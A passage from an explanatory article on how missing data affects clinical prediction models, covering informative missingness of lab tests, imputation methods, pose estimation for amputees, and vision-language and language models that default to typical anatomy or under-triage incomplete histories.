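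The test results themselves were far less informative. Among patients who had the test, lactate averaged 2.1 in those who deteriorated and 1.5 in those who didn't, both within the hospital's normal range.

Some of this contrast probably comes from the mix of wards. About 64% of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where only 10 patients deteriorated, compared with 207 in internal medicine. So a blank may partly indicate that the patient is in obstetrics and gynaecology, which the model could learn more directly from a ward field.

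*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) describes a 2018 *BMJ* study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber. The study found that for many common laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor requested the test predicted death within three years better than the result did. A test ordered at three in the morning, for example, suggests that someone was worried about the patient. The study also found that the presence of an order was associated with survival, whatever the result.

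### Three comparisons of methods

Sim and colleagues tested VC-MAES, a commercial early-warning model that predicts deterioration up to six hours ahead. Seven of the researchers worked for its maker, AITRICS. The model requires age and five vital signs, and it can use 13 further values, 11 of them from laboratory tests. When a value is missing, the model uses the last recorded one or, if there is none, substitutes a normal value. The hospital assesses consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers entered every ward patient as fully alert.

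The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Laboratory values given to VC-MAES | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real results, blanks filled by the model's usual method | 0.918 |
| None: all real results removed and the usual method applied | 0.896 |
| Real results, blanks filled with random values near the average | 0.883 |
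| Real results, blanks filled by multiple imputation | 0.827 |

Filling blanks with values near the average was worse than giving the model no real laboratory results, mainly because it caused more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deteriorations, the false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 21.7%. Stable patients had most of the blanks, so they received most of the slightly abnormal filled-in values.

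The comparison favours the model's usual method in one respect, because VC-MAES had presumably learned from data with normal values in the blanks, and Sim and colleagues describe no retraining for the alternatives. But the near-average method still performed worse than the usual method despite an unfair advantage of its own. Sim and colleagues drew its values separately for patients who did and did not deteriorate, which no hospital could do in advance.

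A separate experiment avoids the retraining problem. The researchers trained one model on age and vital signs alone, and another that also received a yes-or-no input for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. The second model had no test results, but its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.831 for the first. Knowing whether tests were ordered therefore added information, but only a modest amount once the model had the vital signs.

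Sun and colleagues trained all models from scratch for each method. They used 105,198 inpatient stays at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, divided into 12-hour blocks, and predicted whether the patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care in the next block. Results for five of the 12 laboratory tests were missing about half the time, and results for the other seven were missing about 90% of the time.

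Combining normal values with carrying the last value forward worked best in the two types of model that processed each block separately. In a recurrent network, which processes the blocks in order, learned embeddings and the "unknown" category worked best, and carrying values forward tended to make predictions worse. Such a network already has Monday's lactate and can detect that Wednesday's is missing, but carrying Monday's result forward hides the gap. Imputing a value from the patient's other data worked worst in all three types of model.

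Digitale and colleagues reached a different ranking with different data. They took the records of 886 children on breathing tubes in intensive care, filled every gap, and then deleted values in 300 copies according to 15 patterns. Carrying the last value forward was generally best, by 1.3% on average. Decision trees that handled blanks directly, by sending them down whichever branch reduced errors in training, did almost as well.

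Digitale and colleagues did not test normal-value imputation or missingness indicators, so their result does not contradict the other two studies. Their setting also suited the method that performed best, because intensive care nurses assess patients at least every four hours and the last value is therefore usually recent. They acknowledge that their way of completing the data may have favoured that method somewhat.

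The three studies support normal-value imputation for tests that doctors order selectively, particularly in models without access to the patient's history. They do not show that the untested patients had normal values, because the method only requires untested patients to be at lower risk than tested ones to achieve a good AUROC.

A missing lactate result also lowered the risk much less at Duke than in Daegu. At Duke, doctors measured lactate at some point in 40% of the patients who deteriorated and 14% of those who did not. A missing result there lowered a patient's risk from about 5% to 3.4%, compared with 3.6% to 0.3% in Daegu. The two studies covered different kinds of patients and different time windows, but a model that had learned the Daegu figure would badly underestimate the risk of Duke patients with no lactate result.

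### When the laboratory goes down

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and doctors order a certain test for the 200 they are worried about. A model whose only input is whether each patient had the test learns the first two rows of this table.

| Situation | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered the test | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Doctor did not order the test | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Laboratory is down, so nobody has the test | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

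One day the laboratory's analyser breaks, so the next 1,000 patients all have blank test results. The model gives each of them a 1% risk and so predicts 10 deaths, but 48 die. The error is worst for the 200 patients whom doctors would have tested. Their risk is still 20%, and the model would have flagged them if the analyser had been working.

The opposite change also causes errors. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the model gives all 1,000 patients a 20% risk and predicts 200 deaths. A real model would also use the test results, so its error would probably be smaller.

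Real models also have other inputs, which offer some protection. When Sim and colleagues removed every laboratory result, in effect simulating an outage, VC-MAES still ranked patients well from their vital signs. But AUROC measures only the ranking. If an outage halved every patient's score, AUROC would not change, even though many sick patients would fall below the alarm threshold.

Groenwold simulated such changes with 20,000 artificial patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome that the model was to predict. One measurement was missing for about half the patients, mostly those at low risk. He trained a model with a missingness indicator and then applied it to a second set of 20,000 patients under four measuring habits:

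- With the same habits as before, the model had an AUROC of 0.70. A model trained and tested on complete data had only 0.66, because the doctors' choice of whom to measure reflected a risk factor that was not in the data.
- When everyone had the measurement, predicted risks were too high by 10 percentage points on average.
- When a random half had it, AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than a coin toss.
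- When nobody had it, the model predicted a risk of about 20% for everyone, although the true average was 34%.

Multiple imputation was worse than the indicator under the original habits (0.62) but better when the gaps were random (0.66). No method was best throughout, so Groenwold advises developers to choose one based on how doctors are likely to order tests once the model is in use.

Using a model can change which tests doctors order. Groenwold gives the example of a heart-risk model that has learned that patients without a cholesterol test do well, because their doctors saw no need for one. If doctors find out that the model uses cholesterol, they may start measuring it in everyone, and whether a patient was tested would no longer help predict risk. He thinks this is more likely with a printed score chart, which lists its inputs, than with software that only displays a warning.

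Good accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data therefore shows that the model has learned the ordering habits there, not that it will stay accurate when they change. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), Singh, Sato and Ohkuma found mixed results when they trained models on intensive care records from one US hospital system and tested them on another. When the models judged from a patient's whole stay whether the patient had developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), adding missingness indicators raised AUROC on the second system's records from 0.889 to 0.907.

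A whole-stay record includes tests that doctors ordered after they began to suspect sepsis. When Singh and colleagues had models predict sepsis every hour using only the data available by then, adding missingness indicators lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.766 to 0.757. The model with indicators caught sepsis earlier but raised more false alarms. In an earlier public contest on the same data, models with elaborate missingness features lost more accuracy at a third hospital, whose data no contestant had seen, than models with simple indicators or none.

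A model's risk score can also mostly reflect what the doctor already thought, a problem that no measure of accuracy picks up. This happens when a doctor orders a lactate test because she is worried and the model raises the patient's risk score because she ordered it. The model is least helpful for a patient nobody has worried about yet, since all his missing results make him look safe.

### Patients who get fewer tests

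Normal-value imputation assumes that a patient went without a test because a doctor judged it unnecessary. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes two other reasons, which affect some groups more than others. Patients may have no insurance that covers the test, no time off work or no hospital nearby. Doctors may also follow guidelines based on a different group's symptoms, as happened when heart disease research focused on men.

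Suppose another 1,000 patients are exactly as ill, but an outage means that only half of the 200 high-risk patients get the test. The other 100 join the untested group, and 20 of them die. Of the 900 patients with a blank result, 28 die, a risk of 3.1%. A model trained on the first group still predicts a 1% risk for these patients, so it underestimates their danger because they received worse care.

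In the records of 36,296 adults in US intensive care, Jeanselme and colleagues found fewer test orders for women, Black patients and publicly insured patients. They point out that medical differences could explain this. They then trained models to predict death within a week and imagined a hospital giving extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

Two versions of multiple imputation, one of which also used the patient's group to estimate missing values, were about equally accurate overall. Statisticians often recommend adding such information, but here it halved the share of Black patients who would get extra care. The model also missed deaths more often among Black patients than among other patients, and adding the group doubled that gap. Yet the same version had the smallest gap between women and men. No method was fairest for every group, so a method's effect on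 a particular group has to be measured.

### Models that depend less on blanks

One remedy is to train a model to avoid asking for values that are likely to be missing. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance, ρ, as the share of patients for whom it uses at least one missing value. Training then minimizes

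prediction error + α × ρ

where a larger α makes the model try harder to avoid blanks.

One example is a decision tree that diagnoses cognitive impairment without ever using a missing value. An ordinary tree begins with the size of the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) on an MRI scan, but 77% of the patients never had a scan. The new tree begins with a short memory and thinking test, and uses the scan only for patients who did badly on the test, all of whom had been scanned. Its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

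On data from patients with suspected dementia, an ordinary random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) relied on missing values for 66% of patients. The missingness-avoiding version did so for 3% and was at least as accurate. For a linear model, avoiding missingness cut that reliance from 64% to 12% but also lowered AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, because a linear model uses the same inputs for every patient and can avoid one only by dropping it for everyone.

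The tree works because doctors scan everyone who does badly on the test. If the scanner breaks, scans will be missing for exactly the patients whose scans the tree needs. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that their models may do worse than models with missing-value indicators when blanks are informative.

Another remedy is Knockout, a training method from Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*. During training, it hides inputs at random and puts a placeholder in their place. The placeholder should be a value that no patient could have, such as −1 for an input that runs from 0 to 1. Since chance alone decides what to hide, the placeholder carries no information about the patient, and the model learns to predict from everything else:

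P(outcome | lactate hidden, other inputs) = P(outcome | other inputs)

Knockout uses a different placeholder for values that were already missing from the training data, because doctors chose not to order those tests. In the outage example, Knockout would hide the test from a random selection of all 1,000 patients, so the model would learn to associate the "hidden" placeholder with a risk of 4.8% and would still associate the "not ordered" placeholder with a risk of 1%. When the laboratory goes down, the hospital's software can switch from "not ordered" to "hidden".

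This method works only if the software knows why a result is missing, so it too needs codes that record the reason. It does not help if doctors gradually order fewer tests to save money, because those blanks are neither random nor the result of old ordering habits. Nguyen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work and warn that the method may work less well with small models or small datasets.

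Knockout was tested on predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years, with one input removed at a time. For the vast majority of inputs, it did better than a model that filled blanks with the average. It also did better than a variant of itself that used the average as its placeholder, which a model cannot tell from a real average result.

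An interpretable model, one that people can read, may also help. Chen, Caruana and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 in *Missing values and imputation in healthcare data*. For example, if a model has a separate risk curve for each test, a sudden dip at a lactate of exactly 1.35 would reveal that thousands of results are fillers and that the patients given them had unusually low risk. A doctor could then ask whether patients with missing results would still be at low risk during an outage.

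### What doctors make of filled-in values

In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at 29 French trauma centres, mostly doctors in anaesthesia and intensive care. They received 55 responses, 20 of them complete. Participants saw three simple models that predicted dangerous blood loss in a patient with a missing value.

When the researchers supplied the average haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), almost all of the 23 people who answered said it did not affect their decision. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." When the researchers filled the blank with zero, most said they would ignore the zero. They preferred to reason from the values they had and their own experience.

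The participants' answers were not entirely consistent. When asked to choose among methods, they picked mean imputation about as often as any other, and they rarely chose multiple imputation, which several distrusted as a black box. The survey had too few volunteers to show how common these views are. But several respondents wanted a clear sign that a value was not a real measurement, and one also wanted to see how uncertain the value was.

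When working out a score by hand, some participants already assume the worst plausible value for a missing result, rather than a normal one, to avoid underestimating the patient's risk. For the man on the ward, that would mean treating his lactate as high until someone measures it. One respondent objected that this can waste resources. If a hospital did it for every patient without a lactate result, alarms would sound almost constantly.

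## Amputees and other bodies with missing parts

Unlike a lactate test that nobody ordered, a missing leg may not leave an empty field, because many medical formulas assume a whole body and have no input for limbs.

Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors generally count 25 or more as overweight and 30 or more as obese. A man who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 80 kg after losing a whole leg has an index of

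80 / 1.75² = 26.1

which is only slightly overweight. But a leg makes up roughly 16% of a person's weight, so his 80 kg is about 84% of what he would weigh with both legs. Restoring the leg gives

(80 / 0.84) / 1.75² = 95.2 / 1.75² = 31.1

and puts him in the obese range. If he had lost the leg below the knee, which is about 6% of body weight, the corrected index would be 27.8. Software therefore needs the level of the amputation, not just the fact that there was one.

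The correction adds 15 kg for the missing leg. An estimated pulse for an amputated foot would be meaningless, but this estimate makes the man's weight comparable with the weights of people with whole bodies. The BMI cut-offs of 25 and 30 are based on those people. The estimate is still rough, since 16% is an average and people's legs differ.

Kidney tests have a similar problem. Muscle produces a waste product called creatinine, which the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. Someone who has lost a leg has less muscle and produces less creatinine, so their blood level can look normal even if their kidneys are failing.

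Laboratories convert the creatinine level into an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter. For a man with a level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the widely used CKD-EPI equation of 2021 is

filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL has an estimated kidney filtration rate of 53 mL/min. Suppose he loses a leg and produces 15% less creatinine (an invented figure). His creatinine falls to about 1.28 and his estimated rate rises to 64, although his kidneys work no better than before. A rate below 60 for at least three months is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease, and his estimated rate no longer meets it. Doctors can avoid most of this error by measuring cystatin C, a protein whose level depends much less on muscle.

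A missingness indicator would not flag either mistake, because the weight and the creatinine level are both present and correct, and the table has no column for whether the patient has lost a leg.

### How a pose model learns to invent a leg

Pose estimation software locates a person's joints in a photograph or video. Clinicians can use it to study how a patient walks. A typical model takes an image and returns a position and a confidence score for every joint on a fixed list.

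The list usually comes from COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators have marked up to 17 points on each body, from the nose to the ankles. Each point has three numbers (x, y, v). x and y give its position, and v is 2 if the point is visible, 1 if it is hidden but the annotator could infer where it is, and 0 if nobody labelled it, in which case x and y are also 0. An amputated ankle is therefore recorded as (0, 0, 0), the same as an ankle outside the picture.

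During training, the model predicts all 17 positions, and a loss function measures how far they are from the labels. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

position loss = average over all joints of [v > 0] × (error in position)

where the square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An unlabelled joint adds nothing to the loss. That is sensible for an ankle outside the picture, because otherwise the model would learn to put such ankles at (0, 0), the corner of the image. But it also means that the model can place an ankle anywhere on an amputee without penalty. Meanwhile, the training images contain a huge number of legs with an ankle below the knee. The model learns that pattern and never gets a correction when it extends the pattern to someone without a lower leg.

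Prostheses cause a different problem. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* that COCO's format requires annotators to mark natural joints on the device. A curved carbon-fibre running blade has no ankle, so any position they choose for one is arbitrary.

An early remedy was to edit the images before the model processed them. Zhou, Iskandar and Chiam (2023), in *Diffusion Models Enable Zero-Shot Pose Estimation for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users*, ran the popular program OpenPose on 16 videos of two people walking with a prosthetic leg and found that its position errors were about twice as large on the prosthetic side. They then used an image generator to replace the prosthesis with a natural leg in every frame, with a prompt that asked for "intact lower limbs, 2 legs" and listed "amputee" as something to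 avoid.

OpenPose did much better on the repainted frames, which may be enough for a clinician measuring knee angles. But repainting deletes the evidence of the amputation, so nobody could tell from the output which leg is natural.

### Labels for a joint that does not exist

Later datasets changed the labels instead. *LDPose* has more than 28,000 images of about 73,000 people and adds labelled points for the ends of residual limbs. A model trained on it can mark where an arm stops, but the dataset does not label prostheses.

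In *AJAHR*, Cho, Choi and Choi (2025) reconstruct the 3D surface of a person's body from one photograph. In their 2D labels, they follow what they call standard practice and set both hidden and amputated joints to (0, 0), which is ignored during training. Their 3D labels distinguish hidden joints from amputated ones.

Cho and colleagues use a body model built as a tree of 24 joints, in which the ankle, for example, branches from the knee. To represent an amputation at the knee, they replace the rotations of the knee and every joint below it with zeros, which collapses the surface of the lower leg to a spot near the knee. But a leg hidden behind a table keeps its ordinary shape. The zeros cannot be confused with a measurement because no real rotation consists only of zeros.

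A separate classifier uses the photograph and the estimated joint positions to label each arm and leg as "not amputated" or as one of three levels of amputation. Photographs of amputees are scarce, so Cho and colleagues generated more than a million artificial ones for training. On artificial test images, the classifier detected 92% of the amputations, but only 76% of its reports of amputation were correct. On photographs of people partly hidden by objects, it was right 95.6% of the time.

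Cho and colleagues also compared their whole system with other body models on web images of amputees. Its average joint error was 129 mm, compared with 146 mm for the model it builds on. Before scoring, they used the correct labels to delete the missing limbs from every model's output, so the comparison measures how well each model posed the rest of the body, not whether it predicted limbs that weren't there.

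ProPose, the dataset that Qi and colleagues introduced, includes absence in its ordinary two-dimensional labels. Each limb joint is typed as biological, prosthetic or absent. If a stump is in plain view with no prosthesis attached, the annotators mark the joints beyond it as both absent and visible (v = 2), because the photograph shows where the limb ends.

Training then uses a position loss and a type loss. The position loss skips absent joints because they have no position, while the type loss covers every joint with v above 0, including absent ones.

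| Ankle in the photograph | Visibility | Type | Position loss | Type loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ankle in view | 2 | Biological | Counts | Counts |
| Prosthetic ankle in view | 2 | Prosthetic | Counts | Counts |
| Stump in view, no lower leg | 2 | Absent | Skipped | Counts |
| Ankle outside the picture | 0 | None | Skipped | Skipped |

The last two rows are identical in COCO, but ProPose penalizes the model for predicting a leg that doesn't exist. Ignoring the weights described below, the type loss for one joint is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct type. For an ankle that doesn't exist, the loss is 3.0 if the model gives "absent" a probability of 5%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%.

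Absent joints are rare, so a model could score well by always answering "biological". To counter this, Qi and colleagues weight each type by one over the square root of its frequency. If there were 10,000 biological ankles and 100 absent ones, each absent ankle would count ten times as much as a biological one, but all the absent ankles together would still have only a tenth of the weight of the biological ones.

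A third loss uses the fact that a limb can end in only one place. If the label marks a stump below the knee, this loss penalizes the model for also giving a high score to a natural ankle on the same leg. Ordinary pose models treat each joint separately, so they can predict both. Adding this loss late in training raised accuracy on stumps from 81.1% to 86.9%.

### A score that leaves out the missing joints

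Accuracy on absent joints varied widely between models, even after Qi and colleagues had trained them all on the new labels. The smallest model, YoloxPose-T, correctly classified 27.7% of absent joints and 89.7% of biological joints. The best, ViTPose-L, correctly classified 85.9% and 98.2%. ViTPose-L's accuracy across all joint types was 97.0%, which obscures the fact that it got about one in seven absent joints wrong.

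Average precision, the standard measure of a pose model, is even less informative. It scores positions, so Qi and colleagues had to exclude absent joints. The table shows three versions of each of two models. The researchers trained the first version on real photographs, the second with artificial images added, and the third with those images and the new losses.

| Model | Training | Average precision | Absent joints correct |
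|---|---|---|---|
| ViTPose-B | Real photographs | 82.0 | 56.6% |
| ViTPose-B | Artificial images added | 81.9 | 58.5% |
| ViTPose-B | New losses as well | 82.0 | 75.8% |
| RTMPose-M | Real photographs | 88.9 | 67.3% |
| RTMPose-M | Artificial images added | 88.7 | 76.0% |
| RTMPose-M | New losses as well | 88.8 | 80.3% |

A developer who looked only at average precision would conclude that nothing had changed. Training on more artificial pictures of amputees made RTMPose-M much better, but ViTPose-B hardly improved until the loss functions were changed too. All the test images were real photographs, so the gains do not come from recognizing the image generator's style.

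*Evaluation Metrics*, a page about the video dataset InclusiveVidPose, warns that the ordinary COCO score assumes every joint is present, so it may penalize a model that correctly reports a missing limb.

The new training lowered ViTPose-B's accuracy on biological joints from 98.2% to 97.5%, which matters because nearly all joints are biological. If 100 of every 100,000 joints in ordinary photographs were absent, then at these rates the model would correctly identify 76 of them but also label about 2,500 biological joints as prosthetic or absent. The number of mislabeled joints might be lower in practice, because ProPose counts stumps as biological and they are harder to classify than intact limbs. Even so, a clinic would do better to use the patient's record of the amputation, if there is one, than to rely on the photograph alone.

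### Hidden legs and invented ones

A model that can report missing limbs can also report a limb as missing when it is present. In *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used sixteen video cameras to film six people with running blades as they walked, jogged, climbed stairs and stepped over hurdles. At the same time, a motion capture system measured the true positions of their joints and blades.

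SAM 3D Body, a leading model with no way to represent an amputation, drew a natural leg where there was a prosthetic blade. AJAHR made the opposite mistake, sometimes classifying a natural limb as amputated when it was hidden. Pose models face a choice between over-closure, where they always draw the leg, and under-closure, where they risk treating a hidden leg as missing.

On the joints that each person did have, SAM 3D Body's average error was 78 mm and AJAHR's was 125 mm. This measure favors SAM 3D Body, because inventing an ankle that the person lacks doesn't increase its error. AJAHR was also at a disadvantage because Cho and colleagues' artificial training images contain no prostheses.

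Wen and colleagues' method keeps SAM 3D Body's natural joints, deletes the invented ones and adds the blade's shape from a different program. A person has to enter the site of the amputation to determine which joints are deleted. The researchers leave automatic detection to future work.

When software that outlines organs on CT scans returns an empty outline for the gallbladder, the result may be correct because a surgeon has removed the organ, or the software may have missed a gallbladder that is there. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (2026) compared the outlines that such software drew on ordinary scans with those it drew on mirror images of the same scans. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), the average scores for the spleen, the gallbladder and the inferior vena cava (the large vein that returns blood from the lower body) were between 0.000 and 0.007.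 The liver scored below 0.4, although the software still produced a usable outline of the heart and aorta on most of the scans.

Some people have mirrored organs, a condition called situs inversus. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, put its frequency at about 1 in 10,000. A program that treated an empty outline in the spleen's usual place as proof of surgery could record that such a patient's healthy spleen had been removed.

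### When a model answers from typical anatomy

Vision-language models have no fixed list of joints, so in principle they can answer that a part is missing. Mayer and colleagues tested 22 of them on AdversarialAnatomyBench, which contains 200 medical images, including photographs, X-rays and CT scans. The benchmark pairs images of unusual anatomy with images of typical anatomy, and the models answer the same simple question about both, such as how many fingers a hand has.

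The models averaged 74% accuracy on the typical images and 29% on the atypical ones. The paper reports a drop of 41% to 51% for the three best models, measured relative to their accuracy on typical images.

| Model | Typical | Atypical | Gap in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.0% | 36.9 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 39.8% | 27.3 | 41% |

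A small gap can reflect poor accuracy on typical images. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest gap, at 7 points, because it was right about only 44% of them.

Most of the wrong answers would have been right for a typical body. The models answered "five" in 80% of cases when shown people with more than five fingers, and "two" in 95% of cases when shown patients whose kidneys had fused into one. When Mayer and colleagues allowed the answer "unsure", models chose it for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, so it was no use for flagging atypical images.

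The obvious remedies did not help much. A prompt that mentioned rare anatomy raised accuracy on atypical images by 5 to 13 points for seven of the eight models tested and lowered it by 6 points for the eighth. More reasoning made almost no difference. In the Qwen3-VL family, increasing model size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised accuracy on atypical images only from 25.0% to 25.9%.

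Many of these images show extra or fused parts. A model that counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand has overlooked something in the picture, which differs from misreading a missing part as normal. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of a bias towards typical anatomy than of how models handle a missing limb. Because its questions test basic perception, it also does not measure how often the errors would change a diagnosis.

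AI models are probably more likely to report the usual number of body parts when some are missing than when there are extras. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited 554 images of animals, vehicles and other familiar subjects to add or remove parts, then asked 16 models to count the parts. The models gave the usual number in 22% to 36% of cases when parts had been added, depending on how many, and in 64% to 67% when parts had been removed. If the same holds for medical images, a benchmark with many extra fingers and few missing ones would underestimate the problem for amputees.

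Alzahrani and colleagues traced the bias to the image rather than the wording of the question. Calling a parrot "an animal" in the question had almost no effect, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognize, raised accuracy on edited images by 4.3 points. Telling the models that some images had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Even with that warning, they averaged 53.8%, compared with 97.8% for people.

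*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a possible mechanism in one model by tracing the internal features that led to its answer. When shown a hand with six fingers, the model answered "5". The image activated a feature that combined the look of a hand with the number five, and this feature fed directly into the answer. The analysis found no feature for six objects and no sign that the model had counted. A hand with four fingers would presumably activate the same feature, but the analysis did not include such an image.

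The most direct test of how models handle limb loss is *IVQA-LD*, from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It has 80,000 question-answer pairs about people with limb differences, covering eight tasks that include counting, locating body parts and classifying function. Leading models struggled with all of them. Training on the dataset improved the models significantly, and ProPose's labels did the same for pose models. The errors therefore seem to come at least partly from what the models learned, not only from the limits of what a photograph can show.

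### Newer models and missing parts

The models tested in AdversarialAnatomyBench date from 2025. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of later models, though it uses photographs of ordinary objects rather than bodies. Each object has one essential part removed, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. In October 2026, Luo, Guo and colleagues asked nine current models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

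The models correctly answered "not visible" on 40% to 70% of the 452 edited photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 70%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. The models answered correctly on 94% to 100% of the unedited photographs, so they could recognize the parts. Three people who did not know which photographs were edited answered correctly on 98% of the edited ones. This slightly overstates human accuracy, because Luo and colleagues redid any edit that at least two of the three got wrong.

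Naming a body part in the question might have suggested that it was there, so Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list the parts they could see. The models left out a part 10% to 14% of the time when it was present and 51% to 80% of the time when it was missing. They therefore listed a missing part 20% to 49% of the time, even though the question hadn't named it.

In one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the failure may arise after the image has been processed. A simple classifier using the model's internal state distinguished edited photographs from originals better than the model's own immediate answers did (an AUROC of about 0.9, against 0.82). When the model reasoned before answering, it was correct on only 29% of the edited photographs. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing body part.

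They also tried telling the models the answer, using a simulated object-detector report that listed the part as "NOT DETECTED". Average accuracy rose from 51% to 58% when the models got the report before the question, and to 66% when they got it afterwards and were asked to reconsider. Depending on the model, 44% to 85% of the original errors remained.

Some caution towards the detector's report was reasonable, because real detectors miss things. When Luo and colleagues ran three detectors on the same photographs, none reliably detected whether the part was there. A surgeon's record of an amputation is much better evidence than a detector's report. But these results suggest that a line in the patient's notes may not stop a model from describing a leg that is not in the photograph.

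## Symptoms that nobody asked about

An empty field is easy to see on a form, but nothing in a conversation marks a symptom that the patient didn't mention and nobody asked about. If a doctor's note about a woman with a headache doesn't record whether the pain came on suddenly, she may have said it didn't, the subject may never have come up, or she may have said it did and nobody wrote it down.

Doctors write "denies sudden onset" when they have asked and the patient has said no. That answer is a finding, and it is stronger evidence than the patient not mentioning a sudden onset.

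The difference matters because a sudden onset is a warning sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people with a new headache, 20 have such a bleed. The pain came on suddenly in 18 of them and in 198 of the other 1,980. If a doctor asks everyone whether the pain came on suddenly, 1,784 people say no, and 2 of them have a bleed. If nobody asks, and half the people with a sudden headache mention it anyway, the remaining 1,892 people in the group say nothing about it, and 11 of them have a bleed.

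| What the reader knows about sudden onset | People | Bleeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient denies it | 1,784 | 2 | 0.11% |
| Nobody asked, and the patient didn't mention it | 1,892 | 11 | 0.58% |
| The note doesn't mention it | 3,676 | 13 | 0.35% |

The last row combines two clinics with 2,000 such patients each. One asks every patient whether the headache was sudden but writes down the answer only when it was, and the other never asks.

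When a patient doesn't mention a sudden headache, the estimated risk here falls from 1% to 0.58%, because some people who had one would have said so. But a program that treats silence as a denial underestimates the risk about fivefold. The error grows if patients rarely volunteer the symptom, and many don't know which details matter.

### The headache that peaked within seconds

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer AI triage tool, which judges how urgently someone needs care, that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, was the worst of her life or began as she lifted a suitcase, and she is not asked about any of this. The tool suggests a tension headache or migraine and, when prompted, lists a subarachnoid haemorrhage as a possibility.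 It then advises against a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine to look for signs of a bleed, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

The case is a hypothetical example. The paper is a Perspective, an opinion article that argues against letting language models triage patients without a clinician. Eight of its 13 authors, including the first, list an affiliation with the company Atman Labs, though the paper declares no conflict of interest. Its argument relies on other groups' experiments, some of which are more directly relevant to the woman's case than others.

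The closest study is *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). Each simulated patient had one of 33 causes of headache or facial pain, with roughly equal numbers of patients for each cause. A scripted doctor asked the questions, and a small language model phrased the answers in the style of, for example, a talkative or a guarded patient. A complete transcript covered 40 clinical features. Others, chosen at random, were cut short and covered only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them.

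OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the transcripts, listed possible diagnoses and advised on tests, drugs and follow-up. For each of three tests (two kinds of head scan and a lumbar puncture), they could answer "yes" or "no", or respond that it was inappropriate to decide from the current information.

| Result | Model | Full history | One fifth of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide about a test | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
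| | GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies sent to routine follow-up or self-care | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Given a full history, GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 84.9%, so the models did not lack medical knowledge. Given only a fifth of the history, they still gave a firm answer about tests in most cases. A firm answer can be sensible, such as ordering a scan when the history is vague. But Auger and Scott report that the models recommended fewer tests as the history shrank, whereas a cautious doctor would order more.

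In the clearest error, the models answered "yes" or "no" to whether a patient with a bleed needed a lumbar puncture, even though the transcript did not include when the headache had started. Doctors typically use a lumbar puncture between 12 hours and 14 days after a bleed, so nobody could tell without the start time whether this patient needed one.

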